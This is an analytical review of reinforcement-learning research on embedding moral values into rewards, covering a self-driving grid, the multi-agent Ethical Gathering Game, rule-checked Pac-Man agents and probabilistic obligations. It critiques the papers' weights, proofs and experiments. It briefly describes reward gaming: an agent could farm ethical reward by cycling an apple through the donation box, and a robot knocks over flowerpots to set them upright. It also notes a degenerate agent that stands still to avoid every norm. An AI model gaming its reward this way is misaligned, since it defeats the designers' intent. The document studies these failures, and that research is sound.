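Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a small grid in which a car drives to its destination past two pedestrians and some bumpy squares. At each step the car moves 0, 1 or 2 squares up, left or right. The pedestrians walk counter-clockwise along pavements and crossings. They choose at random which crossing to take, and at one square they stop for a step half the time. The car observes their positions but cannot predict their next moves with certainty.

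The agent receives an achievement reward of 14 at the destination and −1 at every other step. It receives a safety reward of −10 for hitting a pedestrian and a comfort reward of −10 for driving over a bumpy square. The workshop experiment used one ranking, with safety first, comfort second and achievement last.

| Policy | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for achievement alone | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
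| Ethical | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The workshop text swaps the −20 and the −7.5 at one point, but the table's order makes more sense. Bumpy squares don't move, so −20 would mean driving over two on every trip. Pedestrians move at random, and −7.5 would mean an average of 0.75 collisions per trip.

The hull contains 14 policies from the starting state, and only the ethical one has a perfect score on both safety and comfort. An agent trained with Q-learning on the combined reward converged to the ethical policy's returns, so after training it reached the destination without hitting anyone or driving over a bump. Complying with both values loses the agent 4 points out of 10, equivalent to about four extra steps.

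The linear programme gave safety the lowest weight even though it is the highest-ranked value. The weights were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. In the combined reward, the car loses 7.5 points for a bumpy square and 5.5 for a pedestrian.

These weights are still correct for this map. The ethical policy avoids both kinds of penalty, so the car never has to choose between a pedestrian and a bump, and the weights only have to make both worse than a delay. The ethical policy's total is 6 whatever the weights on safety and comfort, so all sufficient weights are equally good by the programme's measure, and a higher safety weight would not score better.

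The same weights could be disastrous on another map. If roadworks forced the car to cross either a square with one pedestrian or one bumpy square, all else being equal, an agent maximising this reward would hit the pedestrian. As with a single value, the designer has to recalculate the weights for each new map. The designer could also require weights to rise with rank, as some protection against forgetting to recalculate them.

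### Changing the order

In the journal version, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the car's ethical behaviour depends on the order of the values. Three values can be ranked in six ways, and achievement is not first in four of them.

On the workshop map, swapping the ranks of safety and comfort could not change the car's behaviour, because the same policy already satisfies both perfectly. The behaviour could change only if achievement moved up the ranking. With safety first, achievement second and comfort last, the car would still avoid pedestrians, but it would drive over bumps whenever that saved time. With comfort first, achievement second and safety last, it would take the fastest route that avoided bumps, and pedestrians would affect its choice only between equally fast routes.

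The workshop experiment is therefore good evidence that moral values can take priority over the task, but it hardly tests a ranking among those values. A better test would include a street where the car can avoid a pedestrian only by driving over a bump. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) recommends looking for such conflicts during design and using them to refine the hierarchy of values and the limits of the vehicle's autonomy.

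Trying a different ranking takes very little computation once the hull is known. The hull contains the best policy for every possible ranking, so the designer only has to sort the policies again and solve a new linear programme.

### What more values cost

Environments with more than three objectives are rare, so for the workshop version Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured computing time in *WalkRoom*, which generates artificial grids with one dimension per value. Each step along a dimension brings a penalty for the corresponding value, and the agent has to find the goal that requires the least movement along the highest-ranked dimensions. The researchers tested every combination of two to nine values and grid lengths of two to nine squares per dimension, running each of the 64 combinations ten times on a 12-core computer.

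Half of the combinations took at most ten seconds on average, while 13 took more than ten hours. On grids seven squares long, nearly all the time went into computing the hull:

| Values | States | Average time for the hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Sorting the policies and solving the linear programme together took less than a fiftieth of a second, even with seven values.

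Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues conclude that computing time grows exponentially with the number of values. In WalkRoom, however, each new value also adds a dimension to the grid. Going from four values to seven multiplies the time by about 3,000 but also multiplies the number of states by 343, so the time per state grows only about ninefold. With nine values on the smallest grid, which has 512 states, the algorithm took no more than ten seconds. Adding a value to an existing map does not usually enlarge the map, so computing time may grow much less than the table suggests. Map size is probably the bigger obstacle for driving, since a real street has far more possible states than any of these grids.

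### Trivial gains and large losses

A strict ranking allows a trivial gain in a higher value to outweigh any loss in a lower one, so a car that ranks comfort above achievement would take an hour's detour to avoid one bump. Policy A ranks above B because it scores one point higher on comfort, even though it scores 50 points lower on achievement, and it would still rank above B if it scored 50,000 points lower.

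People who work on automated vehicles seem to rank only some values strictly. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) drew on interviews with 18 experts and applied the results to a vehicle overtaking a cyclist. The experts consistently put safety first, but they were willing to compromise on efficiency, comfort and public acceptance, and even compliance with traffic rules depended on the context. This supports ranking the most important values strictly and balancing the rest with something like a weighted sum.

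Strict ranking causes problems even for the top value once there is risk. Driving in real traffic always carries some chance of hitting a pedestrian, while staying parked carries practically none, so if safety ranks first and is measured by expected collisions, the ethical policy is to stay parked. The workshop car avoided this problem because its map contained a route with no collisions. Risk also tends to make the lower values irrelevant, since comfort matters only when two policies tie on expected collisions, and they rarely tie exactly.

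*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) models an even stricter view, an absolute moral theory on which any probability of breaking the law is wrong. Under that theory, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the law and a plan with a 50% chance are both wrong. An agent that applies a ranking of values to expected returns would choose the plan with the smaller risk, but it would give up any amount of comfort and achievement to reduce that risk further.

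The workshop version does not directly answer the objection. It defends placing achievement below higher standards, but that does not explain why one point of comfort should be worth any delay. It also notes that ethicists regard the main principles of bioethics as equally important at first sight, although people commonly rank some above others in a particular application. A designer could use this to argue that a ranking needs to make sense only for the choices that arise in one application. This defence is fair if the application never involves accepting a large loss for a trivial gain, which the designer has to check.

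Values could also share a rank, as in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), which can compare plans by how many values they satisfy at each priority level. Comfort and achievement could then both rank below safety. Satisfying one more value at a higher level would still outweigh all the values below it.

A tolerance deals with trivial gains more directly. The designer treats policies as tied on a value if they come close enough to the best, then uses the next value to choose among them. With a tolerance of one point on comfort, B replaces A. The car might drive instead of staying parked if the tolerance were one collision in a billion trips. However, somebody has to choose these numbers, and a tolerance can select policies that no weighted sum would. If the delivery robot had a tolerance of one crushed square of flowerbed, it would take the corner route, which is not the best at any weight,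 so a linear programme could not find weights that produce that route.

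## Sharing apples in the Ethical Gathering Game

The car and the agent with the garbage were the only learners in their worlds, so each of their policies had a definite return. When several agents learn at once, each agent's return also depends on what the others have learned, so its best policy may change when the others change theirs.

A group based mainly at Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute has extended ethical embedding to this case, first with an exact method for small games and then with an approximate one for large games. It tested both methods in the Ethical Gathering Game, where the moral value is beneficence, or acting to benefit others.

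### The donation box

Agents walk around a grid and collect apples by stepping on them. Each agent needs a certain number of apples to survive. Able agents collect them easily, while weak agents often fail and tend not to gather enough on their own. Any agent can put an apple in a shared donation box or take one out, so the able agents can feed the weak ones. The game adapts the older Gathering Game, in which the problem was that greedy agents used up the apples.

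The task reward concerns the agent's own survival. An agent earns 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point for each step when it has too few apples to survive and for each apple it donates. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating an apple the agent does not need and −1 for taking one from the box when it already has enough.

With an ethical weight of w, donating a spare apple changes the agent's combined reward by 0.7w − 1. The agent gains from this only if w is above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Donating also takes a step the agent could have used to walk toward another apple, which probably explains why all the weights the researchers found for this game are higher than 1.43.

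### Equilibria

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its own return by changing only its own policy. Such an equilibrium can be a bad outcome. Without an ethical reward, donating only loses an agent points, so the agents can settle into an equilibrium in which nobody donates and the weak agents starve.

A game can also have several equilibria. Suppose a child falls into a pond and either of two passers-by could rescue it, but each would rather the other did. In one equilibrium the first person goes in, and in another the second does, so the best choice for each depends on what the other does. A *dominant* policy is the best response to anything the other agents do, so an agent that has one can learn it without predicting their behaviour.

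In an *ethical equilibrium*, no agent can raise its own ethical return by changing only its own policy. In a *best-ethical equilibrium*, each agent also gets the highest task return it can among the policies that maximize its ethical return, given the other agents' policies. This applies the lexicographic order from the single-agent case, ethics first and then the task, to every agent at once.

The designer wants a weight that makes a best-ethical equilibrium an equilibrium of the combined reward. *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2022) sets the goal that *all* Nash equilibria of the combined reward should be best-ethical. The 2023 version of the exact method requires only that at least one dominant equilibrium be best-ethical. This goal is weaker because agents could settle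 into another equilibrium, unless the dominant policies are strictly better than every alternative, in which case no other equilibrium exists.

### The exact method

The 2023 paper's main theorem covers finite games in which every agent has a policy that is ethically best whatever the others do, and that also has the highest task return among its ethical policies. In these games, if all agents share a large enough weight on the ethical reward, these policies form a dominant equilibrium under the combined reward. The proof rules out unethical policies in the same way as the single-agent proof.

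To find the weight, the designer splits the game into single-agent problems. First, the designer fixes all agents but one to an arbitrary policy, such as standing still, and computes the remaining agent's best policy with ethics ranked first. Repeating this for each agent gives the ethical equilibrium. The choice of arbitrary policy doesn't matter because a dominant policy is best whatever the other agents do. Next, the designer fixes all agents but one to the ethical policies just found and runs the single-agent embedding for the remaining agent. The designer repeats this for each agent and uses the largest resulting weight for all of them.

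This last step also assumes that an agent is hardest to motivate when all the others already behave ethically. If so, a weight that is sufficient in that case is sufficient however the others behave. The assumption suits cases like the pond, where a few helpers are enough.

The researchers tested the method on a 4-by-3 grid with three apple squares, one able agent and one weak agent. Each agent needed 10 apples to survive. They varied the capacity of the donation box and ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each version. This table shows the average apple counts at the end of a run.

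| Box capacity | Ethical weight | Weak agent's apples | Able agent's apples | Apples in the box | Both survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no ethical reward) | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% |
| 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% |

For the box of 5, the able agent needed a weight of only 1.6, while the weak agent needed 2.6. The able agent learned to secure its own 10 apples first and then donate. The weak agent learned to take apples until it had enough, and then to donate too.

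With the smallest box, both agents always survive, and the able agent ends up with 7 fewer apples (20%) than without an ethical reward. Larger boxes cannot improve survival, but they raise the able agent's loss to 58%. They do make the agents more equal, which the researchers count as an advantage. But the weak agent has fewer apples with the largest box than with the smallest, and about 15 apples are left unused in the box at the end. The agents keep donating until the box is full because the ethical reward depends on donating surplus apples, whether or not anyone needs them.

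### An apple in and out of the box

The same reward also leaves a gap in the theory. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues keep the strict definition from the single-agent case, in which an ethical policy must have both the highest norm return and the highest praise return. When the box is full and nobody is hungry, an agent can earn more praise only by taking an apple out, which violates the norm, and then putting it back. No policy maximizes both returns in this case, so strictly speaking the theorem does not apply, as with the bin in the private garden.

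In the experiments this does no harm because the bonus of 0.7 is smaller than the penalty of 1, so taking an apple out of the box and putting it back always loses ethical reward. But under the theory behind the exact method, the size of the bonus doesn't matter, and it could be 2.34 instead. With that bonus and the discount of 0.8 used on the small grid, each round trip would gain about 2.34 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.87 points of ethical return. An agent could then collect rewards indefinitely by moving one apple in and out of the box, like the robot that knocks over flowerpots to set them upright. The designer therefore has to keep the bonus below the penalty, or specify the reward so that returning a taken apple earns nothing.

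### Larger games

The exact method was already hard to use on the small grid, which has more than 5 million states when apples are counted exactly. The researchers reduced this to 18,432 by grouping the counts into categories such as "some but not enough". In the original Gathering Game, which has a map of 16 by 32 squares, the positions of five agents alone can combine in about 35 trillion ways. With five agents, the game probably has more than 10⁶⁴ states in total, too many for any table of scores to cover.

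In *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) replaced the tables with neural networks. Each agent saw only the 9-by-9 area around it. The researchers first trained the agents with a weight of 10, which they took to be more than enough, and used the result as a model of ethical behaviour. They then trained the agents again with a weight of 0 and calculated the weight at which the two sets of returns balance.

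Raising the weight from 0 to 10 lowered one able agent's task return from −125.33 to −164.65, a loss of 39.32, and raised its ethical return from −0.28 to 15.33, a gain of 15.61. The loss from behaving ethically equals the weighted gain at a weight of 39.32/15.61, or about 2.5. This was the highest figure among the five agents, so the researchers added a small margin and trained all of them again at 2.6. All five agents survived in every one of 1,000 simulations, whereas at a weight of 0 there were no simulations in which all five survived. At 2.6, no agent took an apple it did not need.

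In a smaller game with one able agent and two weak ones, compliance lowered only the able agent's task return. With the ethical reward weighted at 2.8, that agent's return was −101, down from −44 without an ethical reward. The weak agents' returns rose from −395 to −261 and from −500 to −215. The combined return rose by 362 points because a hungry agent loses a point at every step and a donated apple can shorten its hunger. In the single-agent games, by contrast, compliance only lowered the task return.

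### Searching for the weight

The starting weight of 10 was a guess. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replaced it, in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (2025), with a *reference policy* that ranks ethics strictly first and needs no weight. No algorithm existed for learning under such a strict, or lexicographic, ranking with several agents, so they built one, MALPPO. It extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. During training, a central network estimates the agents' returns from all their observations, but afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a workshop version of the same work, explains that the algorithm enforces the ranking with Lagrange multipliers, which are in effect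 penalties whose size the algorithm adjusts as it learns.

The second step is to find the lowest weight at which agents trained on the combined reward behave about as ethically as the reference policy. To test a weight, the researchers train the agents with it and add up their ethical returns. The weight passes if this sum is within 4 points of the reference policy's.

Testing every weight would take far too long, so a *binary search* halves the range of possible weights after each test. It starts with the range from 0, which is certainly too low, to 10, which the designer assumes is high enough, and tests the midpoint. If 5 passes, the search continues between 0 and 5. Otherwise, it continues between 5 and 10. It stops when the range is no wider than 0.2 and returns the upper end. In a game with two able agents and three weak ones, the weights 5 and 2.5 passed, while 1.25, 1.875, 2.19 and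 2.34 failed, so the search returned 2.5. With four able agents and one weak one, it returned 1.72.

Finally, the researchers build the combined reward with this weight and train new agents on it. These agents learn independently, without the central network that coordinated training during the search, because the reward also has to work for agents that other people train.

None of this proves that the agents will behave ethically. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume that a sufficient weight exists, and they use the tolerance test and the trial with independent learners in place of the proof. The test compares the returns the agents got but does not check whether any agent could do better by changing its policy, so it cannot establish that they have reached an equilibrium. The trial is useful evidence, but it covers only one algorithm, another variant of PPO, and the aim was an environment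 that works with any algorithm.

Chance can also mislead the search, because it trains the agents only once at each weight. If they happened to learn badly at a weight of 5, the search would permanently discard every lower weight. Repeating each run would reduce this risk, but training takes the most computation.

### Five agents and forty apples

In both games, five agents each had 500 steps to collect 40 apples, and the donation box held up to 15 apples. An able agent had an 85% chance of picking up an apple it stepped on, and a weak agent had a 15% chance. The researchers measured how often all five survived.

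| Policies | Two able, three weak | Four able, one weak |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| Learned from the combined reward | 100% | 98% |
| Learned without ethical reward | 10% | 66% |

The combined reward clearly works by this measure. The improvement is largest in the first game, where most agents are weak and the able agents have to give the most. Their average ethical return of 17.9 means that they donated at least 25 apples each per run, on average. In the second game, the average return was 7.3, or at least 10 apples each. This smaller burden may be why the second game needs a lower weight. The tolerance of 4 points is also more lenient in the second game, where it is 14% of the reference policy's ethical return, compared with 10% in the first.

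The last row shows that all five agents survived in two thirds of the runs in the second game without any ethical reward. This contradicts Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, who say that weak agents in these settings cannot survive unless the able ones learn to help them. The weak agent in the second game often survives without help, so the method's benefit there is to make its survival reliable.

Weights of 5 or more lowered the agents' task returns and added very little ethical return. In the exact theory, every weight above the threshold leads to the same kind of equilibrium, so the loss probably comes from the learning itself. Mayoral Macau and colleagues warn that very large rewards destabilise the training of neural networks and can lead agents to disregard their task. In the Public Civility Game, a generous weight gave an imperfect learner a safety margin without a drawback, but with deep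 learners that margin may lower task returns. A middle course would be a weight moderately above the one the search returns, because at 1.72 a donation gains the giver only 0.2 points, and a small error in the giver's estimates could cancel that out.

### The weak agent's loss

An agent counts as surviving if it reaches 40 apples, whether it gets there just before the end or early enough to spend the rest of the run with plenty. In the game with four able agents, the survival rates are close, at 99% and 98%, but the returns differ.

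| Agents | Ethical return, reference | Ethical return, learned | Task return, reference | Task return, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four able agents together | 28.22 | 29.25 | 75.10 | 78.50 |
| Weak agent | 0.83 | 0.00 | −7.93 | −18.10 |
| All five | 29.05 | 29.25 | 67.17 | 60.40 |

The weak agent's task return fell by about 10 points and the able agents gained 3.4 points combined, so the group was worse off than under the reference policy. According to Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, the able agents learned to gather more apples in the same time, which left fewer for the weak ones. As a result, the weak agent probably spent longer below the survival threshold. It sometimes had an apple to give away under the reference policy, but it almost never donated under the learned policy.

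With three weak agents, the pattern was milder. The weak agents' average task return fell from −7.8 to −9.8, while the two able agents' average rose slightly.

The tolerance test cannot detect such a shift. In the game with four able agents, the total ethical return differs from the reference by 0.2 points, within the tolerance of 4, because the able agents' extra donations make up for the weak agent's missing ones. The weak agent's ethical return under the reference policy was 0.83, so losing all of it would not change the test result. Comparing the agents one by one would help a little, but hunger appears only in the task return, which the test does not measure. For a value like beneficence, the designer should also check how the worst-off agent fares.

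It isn't clear that the low weight caused the loss. In the 2024 experiments, where the same algorithm produced both sets of policies, every weak agent had a higher task return at the final weight than at the reference weight of 10. In the 2025 experiments, the reference policy came from MALPPO, with one network shared by all the agents, while each final agent trained its own network. The change of algorithm could therefore explain some or all of the loss. Training the independent agents at several weights would separate the two explanations.

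### What the search costs

On the small grid, the exact method took an hour on a 12-core computer to calculate a weight, and training the agents afterwards took 24 hours. The approximate method finds the weight by training agents. The designer trains one set for the reference policy and six more for the search before anyone can use the environment.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report a total of 420 million steps for each game. They also report 80 million steps for the reference policy and an average of 70 million for each of the six search runs. The search runs alone add up to 420 million, so the stated total seems to leave out the reference policy. Including it brings the total to 500 million steps, or a million runs of the game. If the 80 million covers the reference policies of both games together, the total is 460 million for each game. These totals don't include the independent learners'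 own training.

Greater precision also requires a lot of training, because each halving of the range takes another 70 million steps. Narrowing the final range from 0.16 to 0.02 would take three more runs, or 210 million steps. A change in the population can require a new search, as the weights of 2.5 and 1.72 show.

Knowing the game can reduce the computation the search needs, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge. The rewards alone show that donating brings no net gain at a weight below 1.43, and the 2024 experiments had found weights of 2.6 and 2.8 for similar games. A search between 1.43 and 4 would have reached the same precision in four runs instead of six, saving about 140 million steps per game. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) also name heavy computation as a drawback of earlier embedding methods, and propose a different method for environments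 in which safety must always come before the task.

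## Explicit rules for Pac-Man

The designers of the Ethical Gathering Game expressed beneficence directly as numbers. A designer can also write a moral value as a rule and let a program work out which actions break it. Several researchers have tried this in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. Touching a ghost normally loses the game, but after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts are "scared" for a while and it can eat them for extra points. The moral rule is that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, which conflicts with the goal of scoring points.

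### An orchestrator and two policies

An early attempt taught the rule by example. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues assumed that the agent can watch others play by the rule but is not told the rule. A 2019 version of the work is titled *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*.

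The method first applies *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for a reward function that makes the demonstrated behaviour the best choice. The reward is a weighted sum of game features. If one feature counts ghosts eaten, and the best policy under the current weights eats two per game while the demonstrators eat none, the algorithm lowers that feature's weight and recomputes the best policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains one policy on the inferred reward and another on the game's points. Pac-Man earns 10 points for a dot, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for a scared ghost, and loses 500 for running into a ghost that is not scared.

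An *orchestrator* then chooses at every step which of the two policies controls Pac-Man. It keeps an estimate of the reward each policy brings in a given situation, along with the estimate's uncertainty. It draws a random value for each policy based on the estimate and its uncertainty, gives control to the policy with the higher value, and updates that policy's estimate when the reward arrives. Because the draws are random, the orchestrator sometimes chooses a policy whose reward is still uncertain.

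The orchestrator's reward is λ times the reward inferred from the demonstrations plus 1 − λ times the game's points. Suppose the inferred penalty for eating a ghost is 100. Since a ghost is worth 200 points, sparing it gives the higher reward only if 100λ is more than 200(1 − λ), so λ must be above two thirds. If the inferred penalty were 200, λ would only have to be above one half. The demonstrations do not determine which penalty is right, because multiplying every inferred reward by the same positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer therefore has to tune λ, much like an ethical weight.

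Noothigattu and colleagues report that their agent learned to play for points, follow the demonstrated constraint, and mix the two. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) summarises the result as a Pac-Man that plays well without eating any ghosts, but expresses caution about calling the constrained policy "moral".

The constrained policy might score poorly if it played the whole game alone, although that would seem safer. People who are good at showing what not to do may be poor at scoring, and they may have demonstrated only some parts of the maze. The orchestrator also lets an observer see which policy is in control at each moment. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this transparency is limited, because the two policies may be impossible to interpret. A designer who wanted to let Pac-Man eat blue ghosts but not orange ones would need new demonstrations, because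 there is no written rule to edit.

### From norms to a proof

Emery Neufeld and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with written norms. In 2021 they introduced the *normative supervisor*, a separate program that checks an agent's actions against the norms. Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* then compared blocking actions that fail this check with penalising them.

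The supervisor uses *defeasible deontic logic*. Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and "defeasible" means that a rule holds unless something overrides it. In traffic law, for example, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A program needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding before it can recognise the permission as an exception to the ban. It also needs a rule for what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object.

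Neufeld's Pac-Man has a duty of benevolence, which the norms spell out in steps:

- Pac-Man ought to be benevolent.
- Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
- Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person.
- Moving into the same cell as a scared ghost counts as eating it.

Suppose a scared blue ghost is in the cell to Pac-Man's right. The supervisor turns the positions and the ghost's condition into facts, adds the norms, and passes both to a theorem prover called SPINdle. The prover derives that moving right counts as eating the blue ghost, which counts as eating a person, which counts as not being benevolent, so Pac-Man must not move right. It derives no prohibition against the other moves. If the designer adds a norm that permits eating blue ghosts, the permission overrides the prohibition, and Pac-Man may also move right.

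The supervisor needs only these facts about the current state, not the probability of each outcome, which the algorithm for the Public Civility Game required. If the norms forbid every available action, a "lesser evil" module scores each action by how much of the norm set it breaks and recommends the one that breaks the least.

Some duties, which philosophers call *contrary-to-duty obligations*, arise only when an agent has broken another duty. For instance, a person who breaks a promise ought to apologise. The supervisor's penalties handle these obligations badly. Suppose the designer tells Pac-Man to back away from scared ghosts and, if it does not back away, at least to stand still. Pac-Man can back away, stand still or advance. Most people would say standing still is a smaller fault than advancing.

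The prover cannot derive that conclusion because the facts describe the state before Pac-Man acts, so they omit the failure to back away that would trigger the duty to stand still. The designer can fix this by adding the action under examination to the facts. But the supervisor also has a strict rule that Pac-Man can do only one thing at a time, so the duty to back away implies that it must neither stand still nor advance. The strict rule overrides the defeasible duty to stand still. Standing still and advancing therefore bring the same penalty, and an agent that is not going to back away has no reason to stand still. Neufeld suggests grading the penalties by how much of the norm set an action breaks, but leaves open whether an agent could learn from them.

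A related difficulty arises when norms conflict. If a duty to rush a dying child to hospital takes priority over the speed limit, the supervisor treats speeding as fully compliant. That seems right for a parent in an emergency but wrong for an agent whose own earlier choices created the conflict, since that agent also avoids a penalty.

### Blocking and penalising

When the supervisor blocks, it removes the forbidden actions and the agent picks the best remaining action. When it penalises, the agent may take any action but receives −1 for each violation during training. Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games on a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost, then tested them for 1,000 games. The supervisor blocked actions only in the test games.

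| Agent in the small maze | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Penalty in training | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Blocking in tests | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalty and blocking | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

With blocking alone, the agent never broke the rule but played very badly, because its old action scores still led it towards the forbidden act, as with the delivery robot whose filter was added after training. Training with the penalty avoided this problem but left one violation in every seven games. Combining the two methods left a single violation, which happened when Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as it ate the power pellet.

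The agent with both methods scores slightly higher than the agent without norms because its additional wins outweigh the ghosts it gives up. A win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, so raising the share of wins by 17.8 percentage points adds about 178 points per game, while eating 0.85 fewer ghosts per game loses about 170. A rule cannot improve on the best unconstrained policy, so the agent without norms had probably not found that policy. Compared with a better-trained agent without norms, the compliant agent's score might have looked worse.

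In a larger maze with two ghosts, a table of scores for every state would be too big, so the agents estimated the scores from a few features of the situation. They trained on 300 games.

| Agent in the large maze | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Penalty in training | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Blocking in tests | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
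| Penalty and blocking | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

Here all three methods lower the score by 21% to 22%, roughly the points the agent would have earned by eating the ghosts it spared. Blocking no longer harms the agent's play, so the collapse in the small maze may have been largely due to the cramped grid. Blocking also no longer prevents every violation, probably because Pac-Man sometimes gets trapped between two scared ghosts and has to eat one. An agent that has learned from penalties can avoid some of these traps. Neufeld recommends combining the methods, and the counts support this, although the difference between 21 and 34 ghosts eaten in 1,000 games is small enough that it could be partly due to chance.

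These penalised agents used an ethical weight. In the small maze, Neufeld also tested agents that ranked compliance strictly above points, and they learned the same policy as the penalised agents. In the large maze, the agent with this ranking stood still at its starting position, where it could not break any norm.

The large maze also showed that an agent's features can omit distinctions the rules depend on. Neufeld added a norm that permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. The penalised agent still avoided both, because its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. The blocking supervisor read the colours directly, so the agent it monitored ate 831 blue ghosts in 1,000 games and no orange ones. Once Neufeld gave the penalised agent a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts, and 20 orange ones by mistake.

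### The size of the penalty

Neufeld claims that penalties produce ethical behaviour whatever their size. In the proof, a policy counts as ethical if no other policy has a smaller total of penalties. Raising the penalty for each violation from 1 to 10 multiplies every policy's total by ten, so the same policies still have the smallest total.

The proof is correct, but it concerns the definition of an ethical policy and does not show that a given agent will learn one. An agent that ranks compliance strictly above points would choose the same policy whatever the size of the penalty, but one that adds weighted scores might not, because the weight has to match the scale of the penalty, as in the Public Civility Game. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, so with a penalty of 1 the ethical weight has to be roughly 200 before eating one lowers Pac-Man's weighted total.

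The experiments do not test the claim, because all of them use a penalty of 1. The claim would not hold under the graded penalties that Neufeld suggests for contrary-to-duty obligations, because once standing still and advancing bring different penalties, the ratio between them affects which policy is best.

### Shields

When the supervisor blocks actions, it is a kind of shield. Designers usually build shields from *temporal logic*, which describes how events may follow one another, as in "the robot never enters the water" or "the drone eventually lands". A program combines such a specification with a simplified model of the environment to work out which moves would lead to an unsafe state. Neufeld considers temporal logic ideal for plain safety limits but awkward for legal and ethical norms, because people have to translate exceptions and "counts as" rules into it by hand, which is error-prone.

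A shield that runs during training can prevent the agent from learning about violations. If the shield blocks every move into the water, the agent never experiences what happens there, and nothing lowers its scores for those moves. It then behaves well only while the shield is running. Results from Neufeld's small maze show how much an agent can depend on its filter. The agent trained without norms ate no ghosts with the supervisor on, but 851 ghosts in 1,000 games with it off. A designer can reduce this dependence by penalising the agent whenever it tries an action that the shield rejects.

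Looking only one step ahead causes a different problem. Alcaraz (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that a small violation now is sometimes better than a worse one later. A supervisor that filters actions before the agent takes them, without learning from their consequences, will block the small violation. When no legal action remains, the agent has to choose among illegal ones, and it has not learned in training which of them lead to more violations.

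### Obligations with a probability

When actions have random outcomes, an agent may be unable to guarantee that it keeps a rule. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a drone that carries biohazardous material past a children's playground to a hospital. Each move succeeds only 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The reward is 10 at the hospital and −1 everywhere else, so the best policy takes the shortest route. The designer states an obligation, such as avoiding the playground with a probability of at least 75%, instead of adding a penalty for the playground.

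In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever all of its optimal policies would bring about. If the fastest route passes close to the playground, the drone's reward gives it no obligation to stay away. They therefore provide one algorithm that checks whether the reward already implies the intended obligation, and another that adjusts the policy until it meets the obligation.

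Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn this into a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise G(π) subject to P(A until B) ≥ p

Here G(π) is the expected task return of policy π. The constraint is that, when the agent follows π from its starting state, the probability that condition A holds until B happens must be at least p. For the drone, A would be "not over the playground" and B would be "at the hospital".

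The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint and goes through the states one at a time. For every action in a state, it calculates the probability of keeping the rule if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy. It discards the actions for which this probability is below p and picks the one with the highest expected return from the rest. It changes the policy only if the return improves, and stops when no change in a single state would help. It needs the probabilities of all outcomes, so it calculates a policy from a model and does not learn by trial and error.

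Makarova and Abbas give a proof that the result always satisfies the constraint and that no permissible change in one state can improve it. The first half of the proof appears to have a gap. The constraint applies to the starting state, but the algorithm checks each state separately. Suppose the drone must avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.8. On the first leg of its flight, the wind blows it over the playground 20% of the time. Otherwise it reaches a crossroads with a slow route that is always safe and a fast one that is safe 80% of the time. With the slow route, the overall probability is 0.8, which is just enough. The fast route also passes the check at the crossroads, because the probability from there is exactly 0.8. But taking it lowers the overall probability to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Recalculating the probability from the starting state before accepting each change would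 close the gap.

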